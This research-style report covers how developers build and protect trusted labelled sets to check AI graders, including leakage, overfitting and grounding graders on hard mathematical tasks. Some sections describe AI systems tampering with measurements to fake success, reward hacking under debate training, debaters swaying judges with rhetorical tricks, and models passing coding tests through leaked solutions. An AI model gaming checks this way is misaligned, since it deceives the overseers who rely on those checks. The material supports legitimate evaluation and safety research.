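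*JudgeBench-Pro* shows how far this kind of selection can go. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) built the set from 620 JudgeBench pairs by having a model rewrite each wrong answer in ten ways, each designed to exploit a bias in model graders. Of the 6,200 resulting pairs, the paper kept only the 1,341 that one grader, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer came first. People then checked these and kept 1,178. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them, while the best of the five models tested, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, did so in 20.4%. Qwen3-32B would get all of them wrong because they were selected for that, although it had failed in both orders on only 22% of the original 6,200. The set is very good at revealing weaknesses, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often graders err on ordinary outputs.

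A grader's score also depends on which model's failures are in the set. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a grader fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

### Weighting a hard sample back to the true mix

The weights used in stratified labelling can make a hard sample representative, provided it includes some easier outputs. In the example, suppose experts label 100 outputs on which the graders disagree, each standing for 10 outputs, and 100 on which they agree, each standing for 90. The experts will find about 20 failures among the disagreements and about one among the agreements. The unweighted pass rate would therefore be about 89%. Weighting the labels gives an estimate that is correct on average, at 97%, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, slightly better than the 1.2 points from 200 random labels.

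The first grader's specificity is still hard to measure. If it rejects 10 of the 20 failures among the disagreements, the estimate depends on the single failure the experts found among the other outputs. The estimate is 66% if the grader rejected that failure and 34% if it accepted it. A sample with no such failure gives 50%, while the true value is 60%.

When selecting outputs, the developer has to record each one's chance of selection, because nobody can work out the weights later from a set of cases chosen because they were interesting.

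### Planted errors and harder tasks

Developers can create as many failures as they want by planting errors in correct outputs. With 100 planted errors, they can measure a grader's detection rate of 70% to within nine points. Getting the same precision from randomly chosen outputs would take 3,300 labels if the model passes 97% of its tasks. But weighting can't correct for the difference between planted and real errors, because nobody knows how often the current model makes each kind of mistake.

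Planted errors also need checking. For its questions about factual accuracy, RewardBench 2 included answers from models told to make subtle mistakes, and kept an answer only if two other models agreed on whether it was accurate. Lai and colleagues instead required at least two of their four human annotators to confirm each of the 1,341 pairs, which took nearly 2,700 judgements. They removed 163 pairs (12%) because the "wrong" answer turned out to be equivalent to the right one. Keeping only pairs that a grader gets wrong raises the share of these faulty pairs, because a grader will often appear to fail when both answers are right.

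Another option is to give the model harder tasks. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) used HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations on which many models had scored zero, though it still used JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 to test graders. If a model passes 60% of a harder set of tasks, 200 random labels will include about 80 failures. But the labels will probably cost more. If each takes an hour instead of five minutes, 200 labels cost $100,000 instead of about $8,300. The grader's error rates on harder tasks may also differ from its error rates on everyday ones.

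### Replacing the set a little at a time

Rolling replacement spreads out the cost of keeping a trusted set current. Suppose a developer has 400 labelled outputs and replaces the oldest 100 with each new release. At five minutes per label, each replacement costs about $4,200. Every output in the set then comes from one of the last four releases.

This keeps the outputs from becoming much easier to grade than current ones, but it adds few failures when failures are rare. If the new model passes 97% of its tasks, the 100 new outputs will contain about three failures. Most of the failures in the set will then come from older, weaker models, and the measured specificity will mainly reflect how often the grader catches those models' mistakes. The developer can add planted errors or disagreements to the new batch, as long as they keep these separate from the random sample.

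### Why some of the set should never change

Some developers prefer to keep the same set for years because changing it makes results from different years hard to compare. Suppose a grader's measured specificity was 70% last year and is 60% this year. If the developer has replaced both the grader and the labelled outputs, the new grader may be worse, or the new outputs may be harder to grade. An established test can also stay in use because it is popular. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports results on RewardBench for this reason, even though the test has biases and scores on it are near the maximum.

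A fixed set alone can't settle the matter either, since it detects changes in the grader but not in the outputs. A better design has a fixed part and a refreshed part. The fixed part keeps the same outputs and labels, apart from correcting labels that prove wrong. The refreshed part is a new random sample from each current model, and only this part should be used to correct that model's score. Comparing the grader's accuracy on the two parts helps to explain a change:

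| Accuracy on the fixed part | Accuracy on the refreshed part | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Lower | Current outputs are harder to grade |
| Lower | Lower | The grader has become worse |
| Higher | Unchanged | The grader is better, but current outputs are harder |

If the old grader is still available, the developer can also run it on the refreshed part to compare the two graders on current outputs without new labels. The study of shelf life did this, testing old and new graders on both old and new answers. Its retrained graders lost at most 3.3 points on older answers, which suggests that retraining a grader on newer outputs will not sharply reduce its accuracy on the fixed part.

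The fixed part will eventually become too easy as well. Once good graders get nearly everything in it right, the developer needs a new one and should run the same graders on the old and new parts for at least one release, so that later results can be linked to earlier ones. The fixed part takes almost no work to reuse, but its outputs and labels have to stay private for as long as it is in use.

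## How trusted sets leak into models and graders

A trusted set gives an independent measurement only if nothing in it has influenced the policy or the grader. That influence can occur even when the files are kept private. A company may train its policy on text that contains the tasks or their reference answers. A developer may put some of the labelled outputs in the grader's prompt as examples, or train the grader on them. Rewriting the prompt until the grader agrees with the labels also fits the grader to the set, even if no label appears in the prompt. And if the policy was trained on the grader's answers, its outputs may match the grader's biases even though neither was exposed to the set.

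A policy that has trained on the tasks will pass them more often than it would pass new ones. If a developer has fitted the grader to the labels, its error rates measured on those labels will usually be too low.

### Choosing the best of 50 prompts

Suppose a developer tests 50 grader prompts on the same 100 labelled outputs. Each prompt is truly 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points. The highest of the 50 results is typically about 2.2 standard errors above the true value, so the top prompt will score about 89%, but it will still be right only 80% of the time on new outputs.

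Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, which reduces the inflation. If their errors correlate at 0.75, the winner will score about 84.5%. If the errors are independent, using 400 outputs instead of 100 has the same effect. The problem also arises when developers select models instead of prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) mentions a leading lab that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the best score.

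Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, repeatedly rewrote a prompt so that DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview would match 540 human labels, then tested it on 108 labels they had kept aside. DeepSeek's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.56 on the first set but only 0.35 on the second. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same prompt, which nobody had tuned to their mistakes, and their kappas changed by at most 0.05 between the two sets. Some of DeepSeek's decline may be chance, since its exact agreement fell only from 55% to 48%.

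The usual defence is to divide the labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends three stages: exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it, with separate labels for the final evaluation. If a developer has 300 labels and keeps 100 for the evaluation, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about eight points. Using all 300 at every stage cuts the margin to about four points, but the score can be too high. If 50 independent prompts each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score about 85%, and the margin of error would exclude the true figure.

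Very small trusted sets are hard to divide between prompting and testing. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 of its 30 expert-labelled samples to supply examples for the grader's prompt and tested the grader on the other ten. The grader's agreement score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On ten questions, that is a net gain of little more than one half-point step for each quality the experts scored.

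Examples can also bias the grader if most of them have the same label. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples in the grader's prompt. Mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while mostly "no" examples left the grader close to the human consensus. A developer who draws examples at random from the outputs of a very good model will get mostly "yes" examples, so deliberately balancing the labels is safer.

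### Reusing the final labels

Using the final labels only once is expensive. Reusing them is risky because each result influences the next prompt, so later prompts are no longer independent of the labels. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout to limit this risk. The developer can study a development set freely, but a program controls access to the final set. For each new prompt, the program does the following:

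1. It calculates the grader's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the accuracy on the development set. The developer learns only that the figures are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the accuracy on the final set with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

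The program also adds noise to the threshold, which further limits what the developer can learn about the final labels. With enough labels, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the true accuracy, no matter how the developer came up with the prompts. The developer can test a very large number of prompts, because only those that overfit the development set use up the budget.

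Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this on random data, where no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They selected 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, checking them against an ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples. The resulting classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on that holdout. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of 50%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule for competitions in which teams submit many entries against hidden labels. For a grader, it works as follows:

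1. The program scores the new grader on the hidden labels.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the program announces it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, the program repeats the previous best score.

With a step of five points, the announced score can rise only about 20 times, so most submissions reveal very little about the labels. For k submissions and n labels, the error in the best score is at most roughly proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound does not cover the other submissions, and a developer whose new prompt fails to beat the best one does not learn how well the new prompt did.

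Announcing every exact score allows much larger errors. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which someone submits sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 300 hidden labels and 50 submissions, the combined answers will appear to be about 59% accurate, although they are no better than coin tosses on any other examples. A developer who keeps combining the prompts that scored well can accidentally inflate their score in the same way.

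### Why a few hundred labels allow few safe queries

The guarantees are very weak for a typical trusted set. With 300 labels and 50 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees the best score only to within about 48 points, at 95% confidence. If the developer had fixed all 50 prompts before seeing any results, a standard bound would guarantee every score to within 11 points. Reducing that 11-point margin to five would take about 1,500 labels.

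The reusable holdout needs even more labels. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' proof, it needs about 1.3 million labels to be accurate within ten points for 50 prompts, even with a budget of one. They say these constants are not intended for direct use, and they used much looser settings in their experiment.

These are worst-case limits, and most developers are not trying to attack their own labels. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 labels behind the public scores. But the limits show that a developer with a few hundred labels can't assume repeated tests are safe. Sharing results between teams increases the risk. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of labels needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. It is safer to choose a few candidates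 on the development set and test them all once on the final set.

### When the policy learned from the grader's relatives

Companies often train models on answers written by other models. If the grader is the model that wrote the answers, or a closely related one, it may favour the trained model's style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then graded pairs of the trained models on two benchmarks with 1,305 questions in total.

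The preference leakage score is how far the win rate a grader gives its own student exceeds the average of the two graders' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each grader gives its own student 60% and the other's student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. For Mistral students trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, the average score was 23.6%. The table shows how the score changed when the grader was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

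| Relationship between the grader and the writer of the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for the students to learn from. The graders could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. Removing stylistic features reduced the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style probably explains much of the effect.

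Not every pair of graders showed the effect. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was near zero, and both pairs with high scores included Gemini. The score also can't show which grader in a pair is biased, because it measures only how far the two disagree in favour of their own students, and there were no human labels to check the grades against.

Li and colleagues used human labels to test remedies for preference leakage. GPT-4 judged comparisons between models related to it, such as Vicuna, and other models. Its rate of wrongly preferring the related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other one. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, while paraphrasing the answers did not help. Preference leakage is therefore another reason to have experts label the policy's own outputs.

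### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a set that failed 18 months after its release, even though three software engineers had reviewed each of the 1,699 coding problems from which OpenAI kept 500. Hidden tests are used to check whether a model's code solves each problem. Such tests also supplied the reference labels in the study of 35 coding agents.

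For the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task had not requested. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems the model often failed, but the flawed problems make up at least 16% of the 500.

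OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task for some problems. GPT-5 knew the official fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had seen or estimate how much exposure raised its score.

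Unstated test requirements and leaked solutions make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that solves the problem independently may fail, while one that has seen the official fix can pass. The tests are therefore more likely to accept correct solutions from models with more exposure, which is a form of differential error. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a required parameter that the task had not specified.

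Epoch AI now marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that set for flaws too.

### What contamination tests can show

A canary string is a unique piece of text that maintainers add to a benchmark so that developers can filter the benchmark out of training data. If a model reproduces the string, it has probably trained on a copy of the files. If it doesn't, it may still have trained on a copy that lacked the string, or learned the answers without memorising the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings depend on developers' cooperation and cannot stop deliberate training on the benchmark.

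*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public files and on every private item. If a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files, the private items have probably leaked. But it is hard to prove that developers never had access to public files. Using a different string for the private items would avoid this problem.

Other tests check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the benchmark's text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these tests suit training that teaches a model to reproduce text. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers instead, so a model can train on the trusted set's tasks without showing the same signs.

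Proof that a model was exposed to benchmark questions doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), small models scored about 10% higher after only eight of 10,000 training steps included benchmark questions. To estimate the effect on a particular model, a developer can compare its pass rates on the old tasks and on similar new ones. With 100 of each and a pass rate near 80%, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the new tasks may also be harder.

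### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and final sets | Stops developers testing a prompt on the labels they tuned it to | Reusing the final set brings the problem back |
| Limited queries | Slows overfitting to the final set | Allows very few tests when labels are scarce |
| Private custody | Keeps tasks and answers out of public training data | Outsiders cannot check the labels |
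| Canary strings | Help developers filter out the set | Depend on cooperation and intact copies |
| Items written after the training cutoff | Rule out earlier training on those items | Later models may train on them |

Using separate sets is the easiest way to protect the grader, while keeping examples private and adding new ones mainly limit the policy's exposure to the trusted examples. None of these defences prevents preference leakage.

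Keeping a trusted set private is difficult when the grader or the policy runs on another company's servers, because every test sends items to that company. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) does not run its private set on any service that cannot guarantee it won't retain the data. It also fixes the test procedure in advance and releases only overall scores. *Double Blind Evals* warns that items can leak into training despite contracts and systems that are supposed to prevent request logging. It proposes running the model and the private tasks inside encrypted hardware, so that neither party sees the other's material. A developer can also avoid sending items to another company by using an open model as the grader and running both it and the policy locally.

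### Secrecy and outside checking

The more private a trusted set is, the harder it is for outsiders to find wrong labels. Its owner could publish a sample, but might choose the best items. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a way to prevent this:

1. The owner calculates a digital fingerprint of every item and registers the fingerprints with several independent servers. The fingerprints don't reveal the items, but the owner can't change an item later without detection.
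2. A few seconds later, a public source that neither the owner nor the auditors control produces a random number.
3. That number determines which items the owner must reveal.
4. Anyone can check that the owner revealed the right items and that they match the fingerprints.

An owner could still register the set several times and publish only the most flattering sample. If ten of 1,000 items are bad, a single 10% sample misses all ten 35% of the time, but an owner who secretly draws five samples gets at least one with no bad items 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor fix a name for the audit in advance, and the servers accept only one registration under that name.

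A random sample is much better at revealing widespread problems than rare ones. A 10% sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one bad item if the set contains 50, but only a 10% chance if it contains one. Sampling also can't show whether the owner left out difficult cases before registering the set.

Each audit also uses up part of the set, because revealed items are no longer private. Replacing 30 of them costs about $1,250 at the medical rate assumed earlier, or $60,000 if each label takes four hours. The owner could instead have outside experts check a sample under a confidentiality agreement. This keeps the items private, but everyone else has to trust those experts.

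## What can anchor a grader when experts cannot label the task

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said some results without a Lean version could contain errors. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

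About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, specialists would have to check the other 216 or so by hand. At two weeks each, that would take one person more than eight years. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

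A developer can't build an ordinary trusted set for work like this, because few people could write the labels and each label would take too long. All the alternatives start from something people or computers can still check.

### Labelling easier tasks

The cheapest alternative is to label easier tasks and assume that what the grader learns from them carries over to harder ones. Researchers call this transfer easy-to-hard generalisation. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained graders on easy tasks and used those graders to reward a policy on hard ones. The method relied on the intuition that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one.

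Early results were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that came from training on hard data, though the share sometimes fell when the difference in difficulty became large. For example, if a model gets 40% of hard questions right with no training labels and 60% after training on hard ones, recovering 80% of the improvement means getting 56% right after training on easy ones. The researchers could only test this on questions that people had labelled reliably, and they couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the answers.

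*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found much weaker transfer from easier problems to hard ones. It trained graders to help choose among a model's candidate answers. On hard problems, a majority vote among the candidates was right 42.9% of the time. A grader trained on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and one also trained on hard problems raised it to 53.4%. The easier labels gave about a third of the gain from training on all three levels. The percentages suggest a test set of fewer than 200 problems, so the gain from the easier labels amounts to about six problems.

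Weak-to-strong generalisation replaces the expert with a weaker model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes the usual test. A weak model learns from correct labels, and a strong model learns from the weak model's labels. A second copy of the strong model learns from correct labels, to show what was achievable. If the weak model scores 70%, the strong model 76% and the second copy 80%, the strong model has recovered 60% of the gap between the other two. The test requires correct labels, so nobody can run it on tasks that experts cannot label, where the method would matter most.

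Whether a weak signal is enough also depends on the model being trained. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very few examples, with noisy rewards, or with rewards based on the models' own outputs. Models that had failed under these conditions succeeded when they were first trained on written-out reasoning. Training on the same prompts without the reasoning didn't help.

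### When the measurements can be faked

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents an early test of generalising from a trusted subset. Measurement tampering is when an AI system manipulates the checks on its work so that a bad outcome looks good. Each example in the paper's four datasets has several automatic measurements and a hidden true outcome. In the trusted part, the measurements always match the true outcome. The untrusted part includes fake successes, where every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. The developer must build a detector that scores real successes above fake ones, without true labels from the untrusted part.

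In one dataset, short Python programs simulate a robber and a protector acting on a vault that contains a diamond. The measurements check the shine, the hardness and the printed description of the contents. All three can be positive after the diamond is gone, for instance if a hard rock has taken its place and somebody has altered the code behind the shine and description measurements. The other datasets contain stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor, edited texts, and programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong.

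One approach is to train a detector on the trusted examples and apply it to the rest. On the stories, some detectors trained this way did worse than chance, giving fake successes the higher scores. Another method used examples whose measurements disagreed, because disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with some checks but not all. This method did best on the stories, but well below a detector trained on the true labels. No method clearly beat the simple ones at recognising faulty programs, the most realistic of the four tasks.

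The models were small and the researchers created the tampering themselves, so the exact scores matter little today. But the geometry study found a similar pattern three years later, in which labels from the easy region helped much less than labels from the hard one.

### Giving the expert a critic

Another option is to keep the expert and add a model that points out possible faults. This assumes experts can recognise faults they would not have found themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One expert wrote that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters but that human reviews made points that come only from years of experience.

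Debate adds a model that argues the opposite case, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for rival claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single model arguing for one claim made no significant difference.

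Judging from these percentages, about 92 people took part in the comparison, so the 57.6% is uncertain by about ten points either way. The participants may have ended up no better than chance. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. When models judged the debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win with rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used long-winded arguments, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had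 changed at least one language model's verdict, so the average trick is probably weaker, but a policy trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that work.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker grader reward a stronger model on code and logic puzzles. A critic read each proposed answer and argued for or against it. For three of five pairs of models, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepted was 7 to 10 points lower than when the proposer argued alone. For the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the grader at recognising wrong answers, and the grader tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. One critique gave most of the benefit, so a developer can leave out the rest of the debate. But five pairs are too few to generalise from, and a developer needs tasks with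 known answers to check whether the critic is better than the grader at recognising wrong answers.

Debate may also help during training. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's verdicts. They also cite a study in which the debaters learned to exploit the grader.

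### A grader that replaced its own experts

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, shows how a developer can move from expert labels to automatic ones. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built its grader as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a model write candidate proofs. Experts scored a random sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
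2. They trained the grader to write an analysis and a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's.
3. A grader could earn this reward by inventing faults in a proof that deserved a low score. Experts therefore scored some of the analyses too, and the researchers used these labels to train a second grader that checks whether the reported faults exist.
4. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score for its analysis. By the second grader's measure, the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

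The grader's score then became the main part of the policy's reward. As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the grader's analyses to work from, then automated the labelling. The grader analyses each proof many times, and for every analysis that reports a fault, the second grader decides by majority vote whether the fault is real. If the second grader confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert ones entirely.

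Shao and colleagues report that these labels aligned well with expert judgement, but they don't give an agreement rate or say how many proofs the experts scored. Experts checked the final system's best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions and judged 20 of the problems fully solved. The proofs for those 20 had each passed all 64 of the system's checks. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the system scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. This is good evidence that the method works on problems that experts can still grade.

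The weak point is the rule that a proof is correct if no analysis finds a fault. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the grader can't recognise the flaw, every analysis will miss it. The next version of the grader will then learn that such proofs are correct, and the policy will get full marks for writing them. Shao and colleagues started each round's policy from the grader, and later graders from a model that could both write and grade proofs, so the policy and grader are likely to miss the same flaws.

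*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still classifies DeepSeekMath-V2 as human-grounded, because its standards come from data and criteria that people supplied. A developer could strengthen that grounding by having experts check a random sample of the proofs that the system labels correct.

### Checking one step at a time

Experts may be able to check each step of a proof that is too long for them to judge as a whole. For *FaithSieve* (2026), experts marked the first wrong step in model-written proofs for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones. Labels like these can be used to test whether a grader rejects a proof for the right reason.

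Graders often don't. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested them on proofs in advanced mathematics, first counting only the verdict and then also requiring a sound explanation.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | Youden's J (verdicts only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 65% | 51% | 0.32 |
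| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 49% | 39% | 0.43 |

GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those cases its reasons were wrong. If the trusted set had only pass-or-fail labels, these verdicts would have counted as successes.

Making the grader examine every step can help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested this on 21 research-level proofs. The step-by-step grader found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones, while three simpler graders repeatedly accepted invalid proofs. With only 10 invalid proofs in the test, however, the true share of invalid proofs it rejects could be as low as about 70%.

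Checking errors also add up over a long proof. If a checker wrongly objects to one correct step in a hundred, a valid proof with 50 steps will pass only 61% of the time. A checker who looks only at the written steps may not notice that the proof has left out a case.

### Formal proof

Lean removes these problems by checking every step mechanically, but it checks the theorem as typed, which may differ from the one intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed. The faithful one states that if the set K is not empty, it contains some x for which f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. The second omits the requirement that K is not empty, which makes the theorem false. The third states that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is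 trivial because x can be y.

This happens often when models do the translating. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems, and all of them produced some statements that compiled but were not faithful. One system produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of all the statements met the researchers' criterion for faithfulness. About a third of the statements that compiled failed the check.

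Translation can also hide errors in the proof itself. *LeanSide* (2026) translated steps from students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and about 19% of the incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the software had fixed a student's small mistake, such as a missing transpose, because the step would not compile otherwise. A grader that relied on the Lean version would have marked those steps correct.

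*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) compares the problem to software verification, where a proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the specification many times before it matched what they wanted.

For a famous open problem, this risk is manageable. The statement is usually short and experts know it well, so they can check its Lean version and leave the long proof to the computer. Checking is harder if the statement depends on many new definitions. Techno-Science also points out that a formal proof does not establish that a result is new or important.

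Formal proofs can supply a trusted set of correct proofs, but not of incorrect ones. A developer could estimate a grader's sensitivity by running it on the ordinary-language versions of OpenAI's formalised results. Measuring specificity requires proofs known to be wrong, and the rest of the collection doesn't supply them, because a proof without a Lean version may still be correct. The formalised results may also be easier to grade than the others.

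### Outcomes that arrive later

Some outputs can be graded without expert labels by waiting to see whether an experiment works or a forecast event happens. But a laboratory will usually run only the experiments that looked promising. Suppose a grader accepts 100 of 1,000 proposed experiments and 60 of those succeed. If 1% of the 900 rejected proposals would also have worked, the grader's sensitivity is 87%. If 5% would have worked, it is 57%. The laboratory can tell these cases apart only by running a random sample of the rejected proposals.

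Forecasts need large samples for a different reason. A 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. To have an 80% chance of detecting that events forecast at 70% really happen only 60% of the time, a developer needs about 170 resolved forecasts, assuming the events are independent. By the time those forecasts resolve, the developer may have replaced both the policy and the grader.

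Corrections to published mathematics are also delayed outcomes. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its manuscripts public, so anyone who saves a grader's verdicts on the originals can compare them with later corrections. A manuscript may have no corrections because it is right or because nobody has read it carefully.

A quicker alternative is to judge an answer by testing what follows from it. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) does this for research-level mathematics when there is no answer key.

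### Planting the flaw in the question

Planting errors in correct outputs requires having correct outputs to start with. For very hard tasks, it can be easier to plant the flaw in the question. If a statement is false, every claimed proof of it is wrong, so nobody has to read the proof to label it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project, asks models to prove false statements and gives full marks to those that clearly recognise the flaw. Answers that claim a proof must be wrong, so they could be used to test graders. They are more realistic than proofs edited to contain an error, because the model made the mistake itself. However, asking models to prove something false may produce unusual mistakes.

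Graders can do badly on this test. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a false algebraic statement that some models "proved" by inventing a property of polynomials. Nearly every leading grader gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another case, a model was asked to prove a false claim about networks and rightly refused to prove the false part. DeepSeek-V3 gave that answer 0.75, partly because of the refusal. These are individual cases, not error rates, but they suggest that some graders grade as if the question were sound.

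The same method can test translation into Lean. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) edits the ordinary-language text, for instance by changing a number, and checks whether the Lean translation changes with it.

Constructed cases are less useful if they are too simple. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested its answer grader on right, wrong and blank answers. The paper reports having no independent labels for free-form answers or paraphrases, which are harder to grade.

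### Whether checking stays easier than producing

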